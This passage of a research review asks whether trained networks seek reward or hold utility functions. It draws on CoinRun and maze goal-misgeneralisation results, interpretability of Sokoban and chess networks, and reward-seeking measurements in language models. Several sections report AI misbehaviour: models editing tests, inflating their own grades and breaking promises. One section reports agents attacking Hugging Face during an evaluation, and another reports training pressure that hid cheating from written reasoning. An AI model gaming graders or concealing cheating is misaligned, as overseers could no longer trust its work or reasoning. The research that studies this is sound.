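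Christiano's and Turner's predictions differ most clearly for a system that knows its grader rewards something other than what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition, unlike Turner's, requires the model to represent the grader. The researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late version from a training run of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other. Christiano's argument implies that this dependence will grow with further training, but on Turner's account, goals learned early could prevent that.

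Cheating on a test is less informative about whether a model seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by Højmark and colleagues, points out that a model can learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward, and that a reward-seeker can behave well when good behaviour earns reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes a test that would also separate reward-seekers from systems that seek high scores for another purpose. Developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, and the model knows that accepting will lead them to retrain it. A reward-seeker accepts. A model that wants to keep its influence after release refuses, to avoid being retrained. A model with a patchwork of narrower motivations might do either, depending on which ones the situation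 triggers. All three could have earned the same reward in training.

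## Experiments that separate the reward from what went with it in training

If every exit door in training was red, we can't tell from the training record whether an agent learned to look for exits or for red things. To find out, researchers train an agent in environments where the reward always coincides with some other feature, freeze its weights, and test it in environments where the two appear separately.

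Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments of this kind on deep reinforcement learning agents. An agent can fail such a test by losing its skill, so that it dies or gets stuck, or by keeping its skill and heading for the wrong thing. They call the second failure goal misgeneralisation.

### A coin at the end of the level

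CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places after training, the agents still cleared the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

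An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. To allow for this, the team estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would collect it, and found that their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent beat its baseline by only 3.63%. The paper suggests that the agent was simply good at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, because it ran straight past the coin without seeking it out.

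The reward function rewarded only collecting the coin, so the problem lay in the choice of training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at collecting it in the tests, and more random placement helped further. In the other 98% of levels, running right and fetching the coin get the same reward, so those levels don't favour either behaviour. But 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 levels in which an agent that only runs right will often miss the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

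The learning algorithm can also affect whether an agent pursues the coin, even when the reward function is the same. *CoinRun* also tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any information about reward there, and this agent did go for the coin.

In the original training levels, "run right" and "go to the end wall" also coincided. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "run right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the end wall". But the value estimates from PPO's critic were highest just before the wall. If the critic were the agent's utility function, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The presence of a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates across 950 images.

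### Corners, colours and keys

The team ran a similar experiment in mazes, where a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. They trained one agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

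In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. The agent would have earned the same training reward by maximising a utility function for yellow things, for diagonal lines or for yellow diagonal lines.

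A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. A utility function that counts keys would explain this, but it explains less well why the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed at the top of the screen. A maximiser of keys would gain nothing by this unless it mistook the display for more keys. The behaviour also fits an agent that heads towards anything that looks like a key.

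### Another utility function, or none?

The CoinRun result is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have a utility function that increases with distance to the right, or it may only have a rule, such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way". In either case, it would run past the coin and through the permeable wall.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to choose between such descriptions, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares how probable the agent's path is if it is seeking some goal with how probable the path is if it is following some fixed rule:

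P(path | goal-seeker) = Σ P(path | R) · P(R), summed over possible rewards R

P(path | rule-follower) = Σ P(path | d) · P(d), summed over possible rules d

They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were the squares themselves, and the rules could respond only to what lay directly ahead. Some paths led from random starting points to the place where the goal used to be, like the maze agent's route to the corner. The method gave these a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeker. Other paths wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, and the method gave these a probability of about 7%. They generated all the paths by formula, so this checks the definition but doesn't show how it would classify the CoinRun agent.

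The answer can also depend heavily on which rules we consider. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to the right and reaches the edge of the grid. If any of the 400 squares could have been its goal, the chance of this path is 1 in 400. If it was following a table that assigns one of four moves to each square at random, the chance is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the goal is the better explanation. But if we consider only four rules, each of which always gives the same move, the chance is 1 in 4, and the rule is the better explanation. CoinRun is close to the second case, because "run right" is about as simple as a rule can be.

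A more decisive test would use levels in which the two descriptions predict different moves. For example, researchers could build CoinRun levels in which the only way to the right-hand end begins by going left. An agent that valued being at the right-hand end, and could find the way, would turn back, while an agent with only the rule would keep pushing against the obstacle. Turning back would be good evidence of a goal, but a failure would be ambiguous, since the agent might value the right-hand end but be unable to plan the detour. The maze agents already do something similar. They found their way to a corner in mazes they had never seen, where the route often leads away from the corner for a while.

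If an agent has a goal, we can ask whether a single utility function describes everything it pursues. To test this, researchers could use some of the agent's choices to estimate how much it values each target, then see how well those estimates predict its other choices.

### A maze network with two targets

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Alex Turner, studied one of the maze agents more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In training, the cheese had always been in the top right five-by-five block of squares. The team collected 5,239 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged, so the agent had to choose between them. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

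The agent's choices were partly predictable from distances in the maze. A statistical model that used three of these distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese if it was close.

A single utility function can produce choices that vary in this way. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1.02, reaching the corner is worth 1, and each step multiplies the value by 0.999, the discount used in training. The agent would then choose the cheese unless it was at least 20 steps farther away than the corner. This calculation depends only on the number of steps, and cheese just behind a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps away. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese also affected the choice, even after they controlled for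 the number of steps to it.

Assigning each target a fixed value doesn't explain the agent's choices, unless the straight-line distance is a proxy for something else, such as the number of steps to the corner. The value of the cheese could instead depend on how near it looks, but it would then change as the agent walked around. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

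They also looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through its layers, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In eleven of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these eleven grids, the team replaced their contents with the numbers it produced for a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

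When the team set a single number in one of the eleven grids to 5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for places far from the agent's usual path to the corner. The moves that led directly to the chosen place had an average probability of 0.647 when the team edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also detect cheese in ways the team didn't find.

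These edits seem to change where the network registers the cheese rather than how much it values it. Another experiment suggests the same. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in the maze, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the agent was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as though the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference had no effect. If these numbers represented the worth of the cheese, adding to them should have made the agent more likely to go for it, unless the network's response was already at its maximum. The experiment found an internal record of where the target is, rather than the estimate of how good an outcome is that the mechanistic reading requires.

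### Frozen networks that follow the reward

The best evidence on the other side comes from the recurrent networks that Wang and colleagues trained on bandit tasks. These networks still change arms when the payouts change, even with their weights frozen. Their training differs from CoinRun's mainly in that they receive their last reward as an input and no particular action earns the reward in every episode.

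One of the experiments uses pictures and is based on a 1949 study of monkeys by the psychologist Harry Harlow. The network sees two images and turns towards one. Throughout an episode, turning towards one image earns a reward of 1 and turning towards the other loses 1. The images swap sides at random, and the next episode uses new ones. To do well, the network has to use the result of its first choice to make the second, because a learned preference for the left side or a particular picture won't help.

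Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the networks on 1,000 images kept out of training. The successful networks picked the rewarded image every time from the second trial on, even if their first choice had been wrong. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached the highest possible performance with a two-layer recurrent network, and 26% with a simpler one.

A simple utility function, the total reward over the episode, correctly predicts what this network will do with pictures it has never seen. A utility function for coins wrongly predicts what the CoinRun agent will do. Both systems learned from reward by similar methods, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine whether a frozen network will follow reward. That depends heavily on what the network can observe and on what else went with the reward in training.

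The bandit networks also made mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but of a different kind. Wang and colleagues trained some of them on pairs of arms whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 1, and these networks did worse on pairs with unrelated chances. Suppose one arm has given a reward 60% of the time over many pulls. In the first setting, the other arm must give a reward about 40% of the time, so trying it is pointless. In the second, if every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the other arm has a 40% probability of being better, and a player with many pulls left should try it. A network that still assumed the chances added up to 1 would lose reward even if it had no other goal.

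Such assumptions also carry over to some problems better than others. Networks trained on easy or medium pairs of arms did well on hard pairs, where the chances of reward were 0.4 and 0.6, but networks trained on hard pairs did poorly on the others. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a network trained this way imitates the ideal player if training has reached its optimum. Even then, it is ideal only for the range of problems used in training.

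### Language models and their graders

With language models, experiments need to separate the task from the grader, the program or model that scores the answers. The simplest way is to let a model grade itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model writes an answer, gives it a grade between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward. If an answer deserves 0.6, the model gets 0.6 for grading it honestly but can get 1 by inflating the grade. The models inflated their grades, as the theory predicts. This supports the training reading, but it doesn't show what the models were aiming for, because training rewarded high grades directly and a model could have just picked up the habit of writing them.

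In ordinary training, developers try to make the grader reward what they want, so a model that cares about the task and one that cares about the grader behave the same way. Researchers could state a different grader preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what the grader rewards. Like moving the coin, changing the belief separates two goals that lead to the same behaviour in ordinary training.

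Their first attempts failed because beliefs about one party spread to others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must want that style too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users, opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks in code and users wanted single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the influence of the grader is:

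gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, ln[R / (1 − R)], because a share already close to 0 or 1 can move only slightly further toward that limit.

They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because that training had been less effective.

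The team then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence rose during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. The grader's influence also rose in the test of promise-keeping. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other, a gap of about 0.7 in log-odds, compared with about 4.2 for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

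Training in which models learned to cheat had an even clearer effect. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. When Højmark and colleagues compared two ways of building a list in code, they found that this training had raised the grader's influence on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 percentage points, but on Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

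These results are the best evidence so far that training can make a language model care about its grader's preferences, but they don't show that the model maximises the grader's approval. Either way of building the list works, so the model gives up almost nothing by following the grader's preference. A model that strictly maximised approval and remembered the preference would follow it every time, producing a gap of 100 points. The first cheating model came close to this, but the second did not. The o3 result also comes from a single training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

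The experiments also don't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

### Evidence from training and use

A model's goal is harder to identify outside controlled experiments. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. This fits the idea that they were seeking a high score. But METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do.

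In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, the use of unintended shortcuts to earn reward, in its production training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as showing that rewarding such shortcuts can make a model misbehave more widely. They add that developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. As in CoinRun, a model can learn different things from the same reward, depending on what goes with it in training.

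*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that training would push models toward this. The rise during o3's training supports his forecast better than isolated incidents do.

Reading a model's written reasoning seems an easier way to learn its motives. In an example OpenAI published from the late o3 version, the model was told not to use code. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone might inspect what it had done, and decided to obey. It behaved correctly, but its stated reason suggests it might have used code if it had been sure nobody would check.

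But models don't always write down such reasons, and training can make them do so less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26% while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

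Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic looked for unspoken reasoning inside its models and found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that are not, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This result is closer to the mechanistic reading than anything in the maze network, because the representation concerns what earns reward, although it need not be an estimate of how much reward.

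The o3 results may not apply to every model. A team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models come from pretraining and further training on example answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

Reward-seeking can also vary between tasks within one model. During o3's training, the grader's influence rose clearly on short programming tasks and in the promise-keeping test, but the evidence was mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. A model with one stable utility function for approval should follow the grader in all of these, as long as it recalls the grader's preference. In some tasks, models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them. Comparing only the runs in which a model recalled the grader's preference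 would help to show whether its goal varies between tasks or only its recall.

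## Evidence from inside networks for values and planning

Tests of behaviour can show that a trained network heads for the cheese, the corner or the grader's approval, but they can't show how it makes the choice. For that, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes inside itself for each input. A network implements a utility function, in the mechanistic sense, if its activations contain a quantity with these properties:

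- Researchers can read it from the activations.
- It tracks how good outcomes are across varied situations, including some unlike the training data.
- Altering it changes the network's choice in the direction that the new worth would predict.

Many quantities have some of these properties and lack others. PPO's critic outputs an estimate of future reward, but an engineer can delete it without changing any choice. A policy's logits have the opposite fault. Raising an action's logit makes the action more likely, but the logits need not show whether the situation is good or bad. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a formula that shows why. For an idealised policy that balances reward against randomness in the best possible way:

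log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

Here τ sets how much randomness the policy allows. If τ is 0.5 and two actions have values of 0.9 and 0.4, their log-probabilities differ by 1, so the better action is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Values of 0.5 and 0 would give the same ratio, so the probabilities don't show how good either action is.

Researchers usually read a quantity from a network's activations by training a probe, a small model that takes the activations as input and predicts the quantity. The probe might succeed by computing the quantity itself, so careful studies compare it with a probe that is given only the raw input, or one trained on the activations of a network with random weights. Even a successful probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also edit the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

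Some people think this search is unnecessary, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require an agent to contain a utility function. In a forum debate that drew on the maze experiments, one participant argued that a policy can act consistently with some value function even if the component labelled "value" disagrees with it, just as collisions conserve momentum even if the objects are labelled with the wrong figures. This is correct, and it supports the behavioural reading. The other side replied that predicting what the agent will do next is harder. An internal quantity could help because researchers could measure it before the agent acts.

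### Must a capable planner learn a utility function?

One alignment researcher has argued that capable planning agents will need a learned utility function. A planner that compares imagined futures needs a way to value each one. The rules of chess and Go do this for finished games, but for most goals nobody can write the function in advance. Suppose designers want a machine to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. If the function scores what the machine's cameras show, the machine loses utility whenever it points them away from its paperclips, so it will keep them pointed there instead of making more. If the function scores the machine's internal model of the world, the designers must know in advance how a future system will represent paperclips, and the function will break when the machine revises its concepts. So the designers will have to train the function on examples of situations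 and their value.

A learned function can be badly wrong about situations unlike its examples, and a planner that looks for the highest score will tend to find those errors. The researcher expected this to produce incoherent actions rather than skilful pursuit of a strange goal. A reader replied that an agent which maximises a function is coherent, however poorly the function matches what its designers wanted. The reply holds if the function is fixed and the planner really maximises it. If experience keeps changing the function, the agent may undo its own earlier work.

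Another reader objected that the argument conflates several things: describing an agent's choices with a utility function that changes over time, updating value estimates with the Bellman equation, learning to predict one's own reward, and training an agent with a learned reward model. Any of these can occur without the others, and an agent may predict reward without pursuing it. For example, someone who refuses a sweet because eating it would strengthen a bad habit is using a prediction about reward to avoid the reward's effects. The reader thought that AI systems would probably have value estimates and would sometimes plan towards explicit goals, but were unlikely to plan using a single utility function covering everything.

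This objection seems right, and it affects what researchers should look for. Comparing futures requires some way to evaluate them, but this could be as limited as detecting that a route is blocked. The argument also applies only to systems that compare futures, and it isn't obvious that a network trained by policy gradient compares them.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside an agent that had learned the game from 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no planning algorithm and no model of the rules. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each layer stores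 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board.

The researchers defined planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the results. They began with two kinds of probe. One predicted whether, and from which direction, the agent would later step onto a given square. The other predicted whether, and in which direction, the agent would push a box off the square. Each probe read only the 32 numbers for that square and had 160 adjustable weights. On 1,000 new episodes, the probes did far better than probes that read the board itself.

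Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first extended an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because something was in the way. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes more accurately predicted what the agent did next.

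To test whether the agent relies on these routes, the team designed levels with a short way and a long way to reach the same result. In half of them the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in the other half the path of a box. The agent normally takes the short way. The team added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. For comparison, the team made the same edits with patterns from untrained, random probes. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

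| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely from one to another, so those averages are rough, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The plans also emerged in training at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more levels when given extra time to think.

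These results are strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from observations of individual levels. The edits also specified which direction to take, not the value of any route or target. Editing the maze network had a similar limitation, since it changed the network's representation of where the cheese was.

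In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They classified 59 as path channels, where high numbers mark the future route of a box or the agent. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

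The weights between the path channels extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, and the same weights spread these back along the route until it disappears. If there are two routes for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these numbers resemble action values. Information about targets and obstacles travels back along a route, much as the result of a game travels back through earlier positions in value iteration, and the box moves in the direction with the higher number. But the numbers don't measure reward. Each step in Sokoban carries a penalty of 0.1, so a route of six steps should be worth 0.4 more than a route of ten steps to the same target, yet the numbers on the longer route are no lower. The network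 usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the other. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes, which would not have worked on a system that compared the routes' total penalties.

The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The evidence for internal planning is very good. The path numbers are a value function only in a loose sense, because they mostly separate routes that work from routes that don't. The network's preference for short routes lies in the timing of its computation, so someone looking for a number that penalises long routes would miss it. The network also has a critic, which the researchers think probably counts the squares on the planned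 routes. If so, the critic's estimate depends on the plan and does not guide it.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

Earlier studies had examined chess networks. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used simple probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. The transformer played strongly without a search program. This shows that one pass through a network can produce good evaluations, although this network learned them from an engine that searches. Its strong play also doesn't show whether it looks ahead internally.

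Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead directly in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network without its search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The researchers changed a small detail of the position, such as removing a piece, and recorded the network's activations. They then copied the activations for a single square into the network while it processed the original position.

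If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land should affect its choice of first move. Copying the activations for that square in layer 10 was equivalent, on average, to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, it was equivalent to lowering the probability from 50% to about 37%. A probe predicted where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

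Jenner and colleagues also found one component that carries information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had at least the effect of a drop from 50% to 18%. They chose difficult tactical puzzles, so they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also didn't test whether it compares different lines of play.

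In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that a chess network considers alternative lines of play. In a set of 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. The network also represented moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was faint. All these effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle.

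Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that when a network considers two lines, its look-ahead doesn't always decide between them. They worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, it favoured the correct move at some middle layer but not at the end. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the look-ahead working normally, though with somewhat smaller effects. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network's final choice was a quiet move.

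Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, also has a value output. The researchers compared its predictions for the positions after the correct move and after the network's final move. In the forgotten puzzles, the policy produced the correct move at a middle layer but a different move at the final output. The value output predicted a better result for the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the network receives only the current position as input when it chooses a move. To compare the values of the next positions, a program has to run the network on each of them. Leela's search does this, and with enough search the engine finds the solutions. Without search, the policy does not reliably choose moves by the values that the same network would assign to the resulting positions. The researchers selected these puzzles because the policy failed on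 them, so the 97% doesn't show how often policy and value disagree in ordinary games.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play too strongly. To check this, they took features of a position that Stockfish's programmers had defined by hand, such as the threats against a player. For each layer, they calculated how much a feature c would change on average if the network chose its move m at that layer:

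Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)], summed over the legal moves m

Compared with earlier layers, the late layers preferred moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The researchers shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

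Of the experiments on game-playing networks described here, this one comes closest to editing a utility function. Yudkowsky predicted that large networks would put weights on aspects of outcomes, and here changing the weight on one aspect changed the choice as expected. However, the researchers found the shift by calculating which change to the activations would move the final probabilities towards riskier moves. They did not find a place where the network estimates the threats that would follow each move, so the network may have only a general habit of playing quiet moves.

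The training objective did not directly cause the habit. When run on the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The network had probably learned that quiet moves are usually right and applied this to rare positions where they aren't.

### What a network keeps when its help is removed

Leela's policy learned by imitating a search, and it lost some solutions that the search would have found. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network's weights retain of guidance given to the search during training. They trained AlphaZero-type networks on 19×19 Go and on 9×9 Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. In some training runs, a hand-written helper program pointed the search towards urgent moves, such as blocking a row that was about to become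 five. The helper acted only on the first move of each search, and the network could learn from it only through the games and move choices that the search produced.

The researchers then measured how often the networks made a defensive move needed to avoid a loss, with the helper on or off and always with an ordinary search of 32 simulations. With the helper off, networks trained without it made the move 13.8% of the time in Gomoku and 0.6% of the time in Go, while networks trained with it did so 26.3% and 33.8% of the time. With the helper on, every network tested scored almost 100%, which the helper's design guarantees. Most of the skill therefore still came from the helper.

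The part that stayed in the weights was also narrow. In a separate test, training with the helper improved defence by 17.3 percentage points on new examples of familiar patterns, but by only 1.3 points on patterns of a new shape. A network that could detect an imminent loss should have detected it in both. Li and colleagues seem to have found learned responses to particular shapes rather than a value that tracks danger across varied situations. But these networks were weak players, and their search was too short to correct many mistakes, so a stronger network might generalise better.

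### Value-like signals in language models

Xu and colleagues looked inside several language models for the value of a half-written answer, meaning its chance of turning out correct. They trained a probe so that its estimate at each point matched its estimate at the next, and its last estimate matched the actual result. The probe worked about as well after they removed its least important inputs, leaving fewer than 1% of a layer's activations. They call the remaining inputs value neurons.

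In the main test, the probe had to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly before the model had written anything. The score is the chance that the probe rates a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over four models and two sets of questions:

| Method of prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
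| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Simple probe on all the activations in a layer | 0.60 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |
| Probability of the model's next token | 0.48 |

The signal exists, but before the answer begins it predicts only slightly better than question length does. For one of the four models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both sets. The comparison may also overstate how well the value neurons predict, because their scores come from whichever amount of pruning worked best. At the end of the answer, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8, though by then the activations could reflect everything the model had written.

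The researchers also tested whether the model's performance depends on these neurons. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, they set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%, and zeroing neurons chosen for predicting the next token didn't lower it. The damage was mostly limited to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on easier maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 on another.

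These effects are large, but changing an estimate of value should have different ones. If the model used these neurons to judge its progress, lowering their activations should make it abandon good approaches, and raising them should make it persist with bad ones. Zeroing them mostly stopped the model from solving the problems, as damage to any part needed for reasoning would. Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and warn that the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, whose removal could do a lot of harm whatever they represent.

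The researchers found a second group of neurons that track how much each new paragraph raises or lowers the chance of success. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. They then used the neurons to guide the models' writing. At each paragraph break, a program generated four possible continuations and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on maths problems across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing at random and 67.3% when asking the model how likely each continuation was to be correct. The outside program makes the choice here, much as AlphaGo's search does with its value network. The activations clearly contain useful information about progress, but a model writing on its own may not use it to choose what to write.

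Predicting success is also different from preferring it, since a student can know that they are about to fail an exam without minding. Training a copy of a model with reward for wrong answers would help to separate the two. Value neurons that track reward should come to respond most strongly when the copy is heading for a wrong answer, while neurons that track correctness should respond as before, even though the copy now chooses differently. Correct answers are also only one kind of outcome, and other researchers have probed language models for utilities fitted to their choices between many kinds.

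## Fitting utility functions to the choices of language models

A value estimate for a maths problem covers only one kind of outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a utility function that ranks many kinds. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In this research, a preference is just a tendency to choose one option over another.

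### From answers to numbers

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so in most experiments the team asked each question ten times in each order. They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. It follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is:

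P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

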